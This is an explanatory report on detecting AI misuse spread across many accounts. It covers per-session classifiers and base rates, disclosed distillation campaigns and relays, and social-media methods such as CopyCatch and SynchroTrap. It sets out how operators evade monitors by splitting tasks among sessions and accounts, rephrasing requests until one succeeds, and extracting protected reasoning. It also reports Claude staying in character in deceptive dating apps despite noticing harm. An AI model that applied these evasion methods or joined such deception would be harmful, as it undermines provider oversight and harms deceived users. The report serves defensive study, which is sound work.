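# Detecting AI misuse that is spread across many accounts

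## Why do checks on single conversations miss misuse spread across accounts?

Companies that sell access to large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid some uses, including fraud, cyberattacks and covert copying of the models themselves. To enforce these rules, they monitor what users ask and what the models answer, often one conversation at a time. An operator with many accounts can divide a forbidden task among them so that no single conversation gives the provider enough reason to act. Detecting distributed misuse means finding such activity from evidence in several accounts. The field borrows from text classification, computer security and the detection of fake accounts on social media.

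An account is the identity under which a provider serves requests. It may not correspond to one person, since a company may serve thousands of customers through one account, and one person may hold fifty accounts. A session is one conversation within an account, or one run of an agent (a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task). A campaign is the activity of one operator, or several working together, in pursuit of one goal across many sessions or accounts.

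### How a provider screens a session

The basic tool is a classifier, a model that scores how harmful a session appears. The provider chooses a threshold, and a score above it leads to a refusal, a review or a ban. A per-session monitor is a classifier that judges each session with no record of the others. Lowering the threshold raises the monitor's recall, which is the share of real misuse it catches, but also raises its false positive rate, which is the share of innocent sessions or accounts it flags.

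*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier reuses the model's own internal computations and needs very little compute. It screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second one that uses more compute. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because it only escalates exchanges. The complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. For an earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while the false positive rate stayed under fixed caps.

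According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers who build on its models, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Developers can attach a stable identifier to each of their end users, which lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the others. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity, and that legitimate security research will occasionally trigger these limits. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more depth, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

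Rules of this kind do keep some record from one session to the next, but that record is tied to an account or an identifier. A new account starts with a clean record, which is why OpenAI asks developers to keep blocked users from signing up again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that the company has become better at handling evidence from several conversations and now gives its monitors a wider view when a user counts as high-risk. That wider view still depends on something first marking the user as high-risk.

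### Three ways past the check

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that are each permissible and combining the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of someone who wants a remote job under a false identity. That person can ask for a cover letter in one session and practice interview answers in another, both of which honest applicants routinely request.

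The same researchers measured how little a single fragment reveals by testing whether Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier, could tell fragments of forbidden questions from fragments of permitted ones. They used AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.60 on fragments and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Training on examples of these same attacks raised the figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

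More training cannot close this gap entirely. Sun, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that when honest users send the same request as an attacker, its text does not show who will combine the answer with other answers. Blocking the request may therefore harm an honest user, but answering it may give an attacker the information they still need.

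Splitting a task also gets more of it past the model's own refusals. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects in three ways: all in one prompt, one per turn of a single conversation, or one per fresh session. They counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The success rate rose from 18.7% with a single prompt to 26% over several turns and 37.4% over separate sessions, and refusals made up a smaller share of the failed runs. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models.

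The gap is wider with agents. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model divide difficult hacking exercises among stronger agents, none of which received the full objective. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that checked each session separately caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only 20% of the distributed ones.

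Harm can also come from volume or repetition, even when the pieces don't combine into anything forbidden. Ten thousand cheerful eighty-word reviews of one restaurant, posted under invented names, are a fraud, though a request for any one of them is harmless. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has the same structure. A worked solution to a school algebra problem helps a pupil, but several million of them make a training set. Providers can cap the number of requests per account, but an operator with enough accounts can stay under the cap on each. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, cites a disclosure by Anthropic that three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, ran more than 16 million exchanges in total through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. Lee built a detector for single sessions on synthetic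 data and left coordinated campaigns out of its task because they are properties of a group.

Finally, an operator can send one request in different wordings, each from a different account, until a version succeeds. The request might be for help writing a bank's notice to its customers, which a model should give to the bank but not to an impostor. Each failure leaves only one borderline session in an account, and borderline sessions are common. Lee observes that a prompt that trips a filter may come from a curious researcher or a typo as easily as from the first probe of an attack.

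An operator who makes enough attempts will probably succeed at least once, even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a matching standard in one of its robustness tests, where the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all n attacks. A rule against repeated violations would quickly end such a series if it came from one account, but not if the operator made each attempt from a different account, because no account would have a second violation.

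### Rare misuse and false alarms

A per-session monitor still catches part of a campaign, but a provider that wants to work outwards from those sessions must first find them among the false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign, and its monitor flags 20% of the campaign's sessions and 1% of all others. Each day it would flag 200 sessions from the campaign and about 100,000 that are false alarms.

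- Of the 1,000 campaign sessions, the monitor flags 200.
- Of the 9,999,000 innocent sessions, it flags about 100,000.

An analyst who opens a random alarm therefore has about a 1 in 500 chance of looking at the campaign. Reviewing every alarm, at five minutes each, would take more than 8,000 working hours a day.

The share of alarms that are true is the monitor's precision. It follows from the base rate, meaning the share of all sessions that belong to a campaign:

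precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Nobody outside the providers knows the true base rate. Lee assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of transactions are malicious and uses the low end, which matches the 1 in 10,000 used here but is also a guess. False alarms can outnumber true ones even at much higher base rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors for a different threat, agents that follow instructions planted by an outsider. One detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879 still produced 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks, 200 times the base rate used here.

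Intrusion detection in computer networks has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. He concluded that a useful detector would need a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000, and argued that with too many false alarms, the person on duty learns to ignore every alarm. In the example with 10 million sessions, a monitor with 20% recall would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 50,000 for half of its alarms to be true.

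A provider can keep its false-alarm rate far below 1%, at least for a narrow subject such as weapons of mass destruction, where Anthropic's figure is 0.05%. Even at that rate, 10 million sessions would produce about 5,000 false alarms, and the 200 true ones would make up about 4% of all alarms. The real share would probably be lower, because a threshold strict enough to give 0.05% would probably catch fewer than 200 of the campaign's innocuous-looking sessions.

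Lowering the threshold to catch more of the campaign makes each alarm less informative, because sessions with lower scores are more likely to be innocent. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor stopped any one of its harmful requests. The best per-session monitor caught 55% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%, but to catch 85% it needed a rate of 9.01%. On 10 million sessions a day, that change would catch about half as many campaigns again but raise false alarms sixfold, from about 147,000 a day to about 900,000. If 1 session in 10,000 is misuse, a monitor that flags every session has perfect recall but a precision of only 1 in 10,000.

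Providers can't avoid the review burden by penalizing accounts automatically. If each session has a 1% false positive rate and errors are independent, an honest customer with 100 sessions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider that banned accounts after a single alarm would lose most of its regular users.

### Adding weak evidence

The odds form of Bayes' rule makes it easier to calculate the effect of grouping sessions. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies this form to the flagging of suspects in large populations. The odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence occurs among the guilty divided by how often it occurs among the innocent. An alarm from the monitor in the example has a likelihood ratio of 20% / 1% = 20, so it turns prior odds of 1 to 10,000 into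 odds of 1 to 500, the same answer as counting alarms gave.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Odds of 1 to 10,000 have a natural logarithm of about −9.2, and even odds have a logarithm of 0. A feature that is about 1.65 times as common in campaign sessions as in innocent ones adds only 0.5 to the log odds. That is much weaker evidence than an alarm, and no provider could act on it alone. But suppose the provider knows that a group of sessions belongs together, the prior odds that the group is part of a campaign are 1 to 10,000, and every session in it shows the feature.

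| Independent sessions in the group | Log odds | Odds that the group belongs to a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 1 | −8.7 | 1 to 6,100 |
| 10 | −4.2 | 1 to 67 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 2.2 to 1 |

With the same classifier, one session barely changes the odds, but twenty bring them to about 2 to 1, which is enough to justify a careful look by an analyst.

Experiments also show gains from combining prompts, though smaller than the ideal sum. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave a language model the most suspicious prompts from one user's history instead of a single prompt. For Llama-3-70B, the larger of two models, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. For a small classifier already trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. An attacker who mixed in many harmless prompts could still increase false positives.

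The table relies on two assumptions, and both can fail. One is that the sessions are independent. A computer security teacher may have twenty sessions that all look slightly suspicious for the same innocent reason, which is the teacher's job. Together, those sessions provide little more evidence than one of them would. If the later sessions add no new information, the odds stay at 1 to 6,100 no matter how many sessions the provider adds up.

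Adding up suspicion scores across sessions also assumes that the provider knows which sessions belong together. The benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues relies on a stable identifier for each user, and Isak and Dressman likewise link sessions by user ID. An operator who puts each of the twenty sessions in a separate account removes that link. A cross-account monitor, which uses evidence from several accounts to judge a request or a group of accounts, then has to infer the group from other signs. Sun and colleagues describe two errors it can make. It can split one operator's sessions into separate histories that each look too weak to flag, or it can merge the sessions of unrelated people, whose slightly unusual behavior then adds up to a high score that none of them deserves. Searching for suspicious groups makes the second error more likely, because some of the millions of possible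 combinations of innocent sessions will have a high total by chance. Adding the scores is therefore safe only when the provider has grounds for the grouping other than the scores themselves.

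## Which campaigns have providers found, and what gave them away?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described campaigns against their models, most of them attempts at distillation. Investigators linked accounts through payment details, login addresses, timing and near-identical prompts, and sometimes through documents in which the operators described their work. All of this evidence can be used to group accounts without relying on suspicion scores.

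### Ordinary prompts in large numbers

Many of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) includes an approximate version of one prompt, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support findings with real data and transparent reasoning. Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Software built on a model often repeats a fixed instruction with every request, so an honest company may also send one instruction tens of thousands of times, but it has little reason to spread those requests over hundreds of accounts.

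The three campaigns left different traces. DeepSeek's was the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges. In many of them, the accounts asked Claude to reason through a task or to grade answers against a marking scheme. The accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, which means spreading requests so that no account carries too many. Investigators then used request metadata, the technical information sent with each request, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

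Moonshot's campaign had over 3.4 million exchanges on coding, data analysis and tool use. It used hundreds of accounts of several types, and the mix of types made them harder to recognise as one operation. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign had over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding agents. Anthropic identified it from metadata and infrastructure, and found that its timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

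Repetition and synchronised timing can show that accounts work together, but not who they work for. Anthropic needed the metadata to determine that, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed its conclusion. Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions, but outsiders cannot check them because it has not published the records behind them. It also does not say which signal it noticed first, so the disclosure is better evidence of what a known campaign looks like than of how to find one.

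Google has reported a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

### How a relay works

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it reports that the labs got around this through relays. A relay, also called a proxy service or transfer station, is a reseller that forwards many customers' requests to the provider through a pool of accounts and passes back the answers. Its operator collects thousands of accounts, often with false identities, stolen payment cards or credentials that belong to legitimate customers. If the provider bans one account, the relay uses another. Anthropic found one relay that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

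When people use a relay, an account no longer corresponds to one person, since each account carries many people's requests and each person's requests may pass through many accounts. Suppose a relay with 20,000 accounts assigns requests to them at random, and one customer sends 2,000. About 1,900 accounts would carry at least one of that customer's requests, but fewer than 100 would carry two or more. Grouping requests by account would therefore separate most of that customer's requests from each other and mix them with other customers' requests.

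Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from September, includes one account that turned out to be part of such a business. More than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour on a complete grant application for research into how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The proposal focused on weakening the virus, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block it. The account was new and had a randomly generated email address. Its logins came through proxies that a banned account farm (an operation that creates accounts in bulk) had also used, a link that nothing in the grant application could have revealed.

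Observers disagree about who runs the relays. According to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Anthropic and the White House mistake them for something a few Chinese labs designed to copy US models. ChinaTalk describes a much larger grey market that has operated in public on GitHub, Taobao, Twitter and Telegram. Anthropic's September cases support part of each view. Requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed through some of the same accounts, as one would expect if all three were customers in a shared market. But MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious links to it. That relay sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect customers' exchanges for training.

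Membership in a relay is therefore good evidence of unauthorised resale but weak evidence of distillation, because many of the customers may just want a cheap coding assistant.

Relays can also supply training data without anyone writing a prompt for that purpose. Some save their customers' exchanges and sell them, and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts that data vendors had obtained through intermediaries. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. A search for prompts that look like training data would miss such requests, because they come from people who want the answers and have ordinary topics and wording.

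### How much each account did

The largest campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. It produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A typical session combined a software task or other long piece of work with an added instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. A student might also ask for this, but Alibaba's system inserted the same wording into every request, so the accounts shared that text.

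Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, which had used disposable email addresses and disguised their location. The ban stopped the accounts Anthropic had linked, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool, which Anthropic had not found, or at least had not removed in time.

OpenAI's case from the same summer involved far less activity per account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to make the company's models reveal protected reasoning, the internal working that they do not show to users. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning in a visible form. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a little of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one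 extraction pattern. By 28 July, when the company shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

The number of requests per account varies widely between campaigns. The table also includes ten days of Moonshot's forwarding and a campaign in which Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, replayed its own users' conversations to Claude to produce training data.

| Activity | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
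|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's distillation at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi's replayed conversations | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Extraction of OpenAI's protected reasoning | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |

These are averages, and they exclude anything else the accounts did, such as work for a relay's other customers. Even so, a limit of 100 requests a day would have badly hampered Alibaba at its peak and hardly affected the other three. A limit low enough to stop the activity OpenAI found would make the service useless to everyone.

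The 4,000 users in OpenAI's case used the same method, but people can do that without working for the same employer, for instance if one of them posts the method online. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know whether all the activity was related, and it attributes only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution and declined to add any, citing security. OpenAI could block the extraction and ban the accounts based on a pattern in the prompts, but could not tell from it how many operators there were.

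### Harm outside the conversation

Unlike distillation, a network of dating apps that Anthropic shut down in 2026 left almost no trace in what its operator asked the model for. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps on which users, most of them unaware, chatted with invented people played by Claude. In two weeks of April, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The apps charged users for messages and advertised the service as entirely human. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to reassure doubtful users on video calls.

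The instructions Claude received looked like those of any companion or role-play app, which many providers allow. The exchanges didn't show the charges or the false advertising. In a few of the sessions Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning touched on the harm, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but it still answered in character. A better classifier might have caught those sessions, but to detect the misuse in the rest, the provider had to know what the app told its users.

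Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese relay networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through general checks for account abuse. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and some of the evidence of deception came from its developer documentation rather than from users' conversations. The documentation described features that hid parts of the apps from app-store reviewers.

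Operators of an influence campaign exposed themselves in a similar way. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. One request was for a comic strip about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on a report in a real regional newspaper. A campaigner or a student might ask for the same thing, and many Americans are sincerely concerned about these prices.

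More unusually, the users wrote in Simplified Chinese but wanted comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, and they connected through services that hid their location. They also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports on building credible personas and hiding the coordination from social media platforms. OpenAI found the resulting comments and images on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. It concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The posts gained no meaningful attention outside the network. OpenAI does not report how many ChatGPT accounts took part, so the case shows what can link accounts but not how well the method works at scale.

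Each operation used the same AI service for its visible product and for the office work behind it. An operator who did the office work elsewhere would have left less for the provider to find.

An alarm from a per-session monitor is sometimes enough to start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus. The application named civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, and that mismatch led investigators to look further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform normally sent the scientists' requests through a service that retained no content, but evidence from other accounts provided context. The platform's developers did their programming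 through relays and accounts with invented identities, and they discussed the scientists as customers in those sessions.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a suspected state-sponsored espionage operation whose operators split an attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate agents. This is decomposition across sessions, but it does not establish that the operators divided the tasks among accounts to avoid detection, so the operation is poor evidence for or against cross-account monitors. It is still relevant because others have adopted the approach, which Anthropic now reports among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

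### The US advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from US models since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly sent requests to providers directly, through cloud platforms, and through third-party services that remove information about the user. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another, and no single provider could see all of this activity.

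According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also described signs that accounts belong together, including similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic. The agencies advise providers to compare the timing and behaviour of accounts, and to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately instead of gradually.

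Some of the activity came from paid subscriptions rather than relays. StepFun allegedly gave its employees access to a shared pool of subscriptions and spread their sessions across it. Heavy use of one subscription is a weak signal, because an honest programmer who used the model at a previous job may also use a new account heavily from the first day. It is a stronger signal when dozens of accounts with similar payment details are all used this way at the same time.

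The advisory repeats some of what the companies had already reported, so it is not entirely independent confirmation. According to SecureWorld, the agencies cite industry disclosures about relays with tens of thousands of accounts, and they include MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic described in February. But the agencies also cover several providers' models and accuse StepFun, which is not among the labs in Anthropic's February and September disclosures. About the Chinese state, they say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and they present no direct evidence that the government ordered them.

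### Is distillation misuse?

Chinese officials reject the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

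Anthropic and the US agencies agree with the ministry that distillation is a legitimate technique, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The accusers object to covert, large-scale distillation without permission, which providers call illicit. The two sides disagree about whether a provider may require permission to distill its model, and about whether the accused companies did what the providers allege.

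Critics also question whether US companies are in a position to complain. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing those companies for training on their work without permission. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not excuse using stolen cards and credentials, which harms people outside the dispute. It also does not excuse Moonshot's alleged forwarding of its customers' confidential data to a competitor.

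Providers also argue that copying is a safety risk, because a copied model may acquire abilities without the safeguards that restrict them in the original. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, watching only for dangerous topics is not enough, because the campaign's harmless coding questions would also contribute to the danger.

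In February Anthropic argued that the rapid progress of the Chinese labs depended in significant part on abilities taken from US models, and that this strengthened the case for restricting chip exports. Its evidence supports these conclusions less well than its others, because a count of exchanges does not show how much those exchanges improved a model. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses and has long supported such restrictions.

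A provider can enforce its rules against false identities and unauthorised resale without settling this dispute. The dispute matters more when the account holder is genuine and only the purpose is in doubt. SecureWorld warns that a large business customer, or a team running benchmark tests on a model, can look much like a distillation campaign. Such customers also send many repetitive requests, and a false alarm could interrupt a working product.

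### The campaigns nobody caught

Providers detected and chose to publish every case here. Anthropic introduces its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found rather than as typical misuse. The signals in the published cases are also the ones that providers already know how to look for. Suppose 100 campaigns share payment methods across their accounts and another 100 do not, and a provider catches 90 of the first group but only 10 of the second. An analyst who studied only the caught campaigns would conclude that 90% of campaigns share payment methods, when the true figure is 50%.

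The published numbers also aren't enough to calculate recall or a false positive rate. OpenAI described its approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It now bans thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, often an entire network at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. Calculating recall would also require the number of such accounts that OpenAI missed, which nobody knows. Calculating the false positive rate would require the number of honest users it banned, and successful appeals would reveal only some of them.

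Trends are just as hard to read. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three labs in February and 151 million to Alibaba alone in September. Distillation may have grown that much, but Anthropic had also built better detectors in the meantime. Banned operators also come back, so one persistent operator can add thousands of accounts to a provider's ban total. The developers of the biology platform regained access within days of their ban and were soon working under new identities. According to Just Security, other accounts took over within hours of Anthropic's bans in the February cases.

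## What did social media platforms learn from hunting networks of fake accounts?

Social media platforms were looking for single operators behind many accounts years before AI providers were. Facebook's engineers published two of their detection methods along with the results of manual checks. Twitter released records of the state campaigns it had removed, which let outside researchers test their own methods. Error rates are therefore easier to study in the platforms' published material than in AI providers' disclosures.

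### Judging conduct instead of content

Facebook attributed much of the abuse it found around the 2016 US election to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that used fake accounts to spread disinformation. From 2018, Facebook removed networks of this kind under a ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (Facebook, 2018) describes such behaviour as people or organisations working together to build networks of accounts and Pages (public profiles for organisations or causes) to deceive others about their identity or activities.

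Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* that the company took accounts down for their behaviour, not for what they posted. If one office posts an opinion under forty invented names, it misleads readers about how many people agree, even if each post is acceptable on its own. By judging conduct, the company also avoids having to decide which political opinions are acceptable.

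The rule also doesn't require Facebook to know who the operator is. In July 2018 it removed 32 Pages and accounts without naming who ran them. Some of their methods matched the IRA's, but those methods were public by then, so another group could have copied them.

Outsiders found it hard to tell what Facebook's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour covered. ISD's *Hoodwinked* (2020), a think tank's study of online manipulation, described the policy as "still somewhat cloaked in mystery" two years later. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined the term as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal that rely centrally on fake accounts. This definition excludes people who coordinate under their own names. By May 2021 the company had counted more than 150 such campaigns in more than 50 countries, according to CJR's *Facebook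 and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

### From a few accounts to a network

An investigation begins with a few suspicious accounts, or seeds, which may come from the platform's own monitoring or an outside tip. Investigators look for other accounts that interact with the seeds or share technical signals with them, then repeat the search from each account they add. In July 2018 the security company FireEye alerted Facebook to a network run from Iran, and Facebook followed that lead to find and remove more accounts. Police and intelligence agencies have evidence from outside the platform, so they can sometimes supply links that the platform cannot see.

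Each step outwards can also bring in an innocent account. If investigators are right about each link 95% of the time and reach an account through a chain of five links, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. One Page in the July 2018 network had a known IRA account as an administrator, but Facebook did not consider this enough to attribute the network to the IRA, partly because authentic political groups had interacted with IRA content before.

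Facebook prefers to remove the whole network at once. Gleicher (2018) reported in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* that the company identified the first of 32 Pages and accounts about two weeks before it removed them all in one morning. Chad Greene, its director of security at the time, explained that acting early can alert an operator, who may then change tactics. His team kept watching a network while it was still learning about it, and acted when further analysis turned up little. It moved sooner if someone might be in physical danger or if an important event was close, as one was that July.

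The first removal can miss some accounts. A week after a takedown around the US midterm elections, Gleicher (2018) wrote in *More Information About Last Week’s Takedowns* that Facebook had found more accounts, bringing the total to 36 Facebook accounts, six Pages and 99 Instagram accounts.

### Accounts that act in step

Investigators can map a network of this size by hand, but they need a starting point. Facebook's engineers had already built a method that searched the whole site for suspicious groups without one. In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) used it to find fake Likes, which sellers use to make a Page look popular.

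Nobody can tell from a single Like whether the user meant it. But accounts are hard to obtain, so anyone selling Likes has to reuse them for many customers, and the customers want their Likes soon. CopyCatch flags a group if at least n users Liked the same m Pages and their Likes for each Page fell within a fixed window of time, such as a week. Each Page has its own window, and the windows can be months apart, so a seller can't avoid detection by pausing between orders. In practice, the researchers loosened the rule so that each user had to meet it for only a set share of the m Pages.

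No computer could check every combination of users and Pages on Facebook. The program instead starts from a large number of randomly chosen Likes and does the following for each:

1. It collects users who Liked that Page at about the same time.
2. It looks for other Pages that many of these users also Liked at about the same time, and keeps the best m.
3. It drops users who match too few of those Pages, adds any others who match enough, and adjusts the time windows to fit the group.
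4. It repeats the previous two steps for several rounds and flags the group if at least n users remain.

Beutel and colleagues call the effect multi-user rate limiting. Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but the researchers give an example with n = 20 users, m = 5 Pages and a window of one week. Suppose a seller with 1,000 accounts takes orders for 100 Pages and fills each order as fully as possible. All 1,000 accounts can Like the first four Pages. From the fifth Page on, a 20th account would complete a suspicious group, so only 19 can Like each Page within a week. With N accounts and M Pages, the number of Likes the seller can deliver at once is

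(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1) = 4,000 + 1,900 − 76 = 5,824

Without the rule, it would be 100,000. Facebook could not limit individual users this strictly, because many honest people Like more than four Pages.

A seller could deliver more by using a different mix of accounts for each order. The best schedule depends on a graph theory problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which had no general solution when the study appeared.

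Facebook staff examined 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had flagged in February 2013, and found that all of them had produced Likes deceptively. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%, and the check did not measure how many groups CopyCatch missed. Only five of the groups used fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four from malware, stolen credentials or trickery, so the accounts in most of the groups probably belonged to real people. Facebook removed some of the flagged users' recent Likes and stopped them from Liking Pages for a month, rather than punishing these victims with a permanent ban.

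Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that users can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, counts two users' actions as a match if they involve the same object within a set time, for example an hour. The object may be something the attacker wants to promote, such as an Instagram profile, or something the attacker has to reuse, such as a network address. SynchroTrap then calculates how similar two users are:

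similarity = matched actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matched actions)

If two accounts each upload 10 photos from one address in a week and 8 of the uploads match, their similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67. If two colleagues on the same office network each upload 10 photos and one upload matches, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster.

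In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns, involving more than two million accounts in total, across five functions of Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples from each function and judged at least 99% of the accounts malicious. Where Facebook already had other detectors, those detectors had missed at least 70% of the accounts.

Part of this precision comes from a rule that discards small clusters. Facebook's staff had found that almost all users in clusters of more than 200 accounts were malicious, so they set the minimum at 200. The July 2018 network, with 32 Pages and accounts, would have been far too small to meet it.

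Cao and colleagues also argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage from an attacker with unlimited accounts, and they derive an upper bound on how many accounts can act on one object without forming a cluster. With hourly matching over a week, the bound is the number of ways to choose 84 hours out of 168, or about 2 × 10⁴⁹. The true maximum may be much lower, but a bound this large gives a platform no practical protection.

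### Accounts that share the same material

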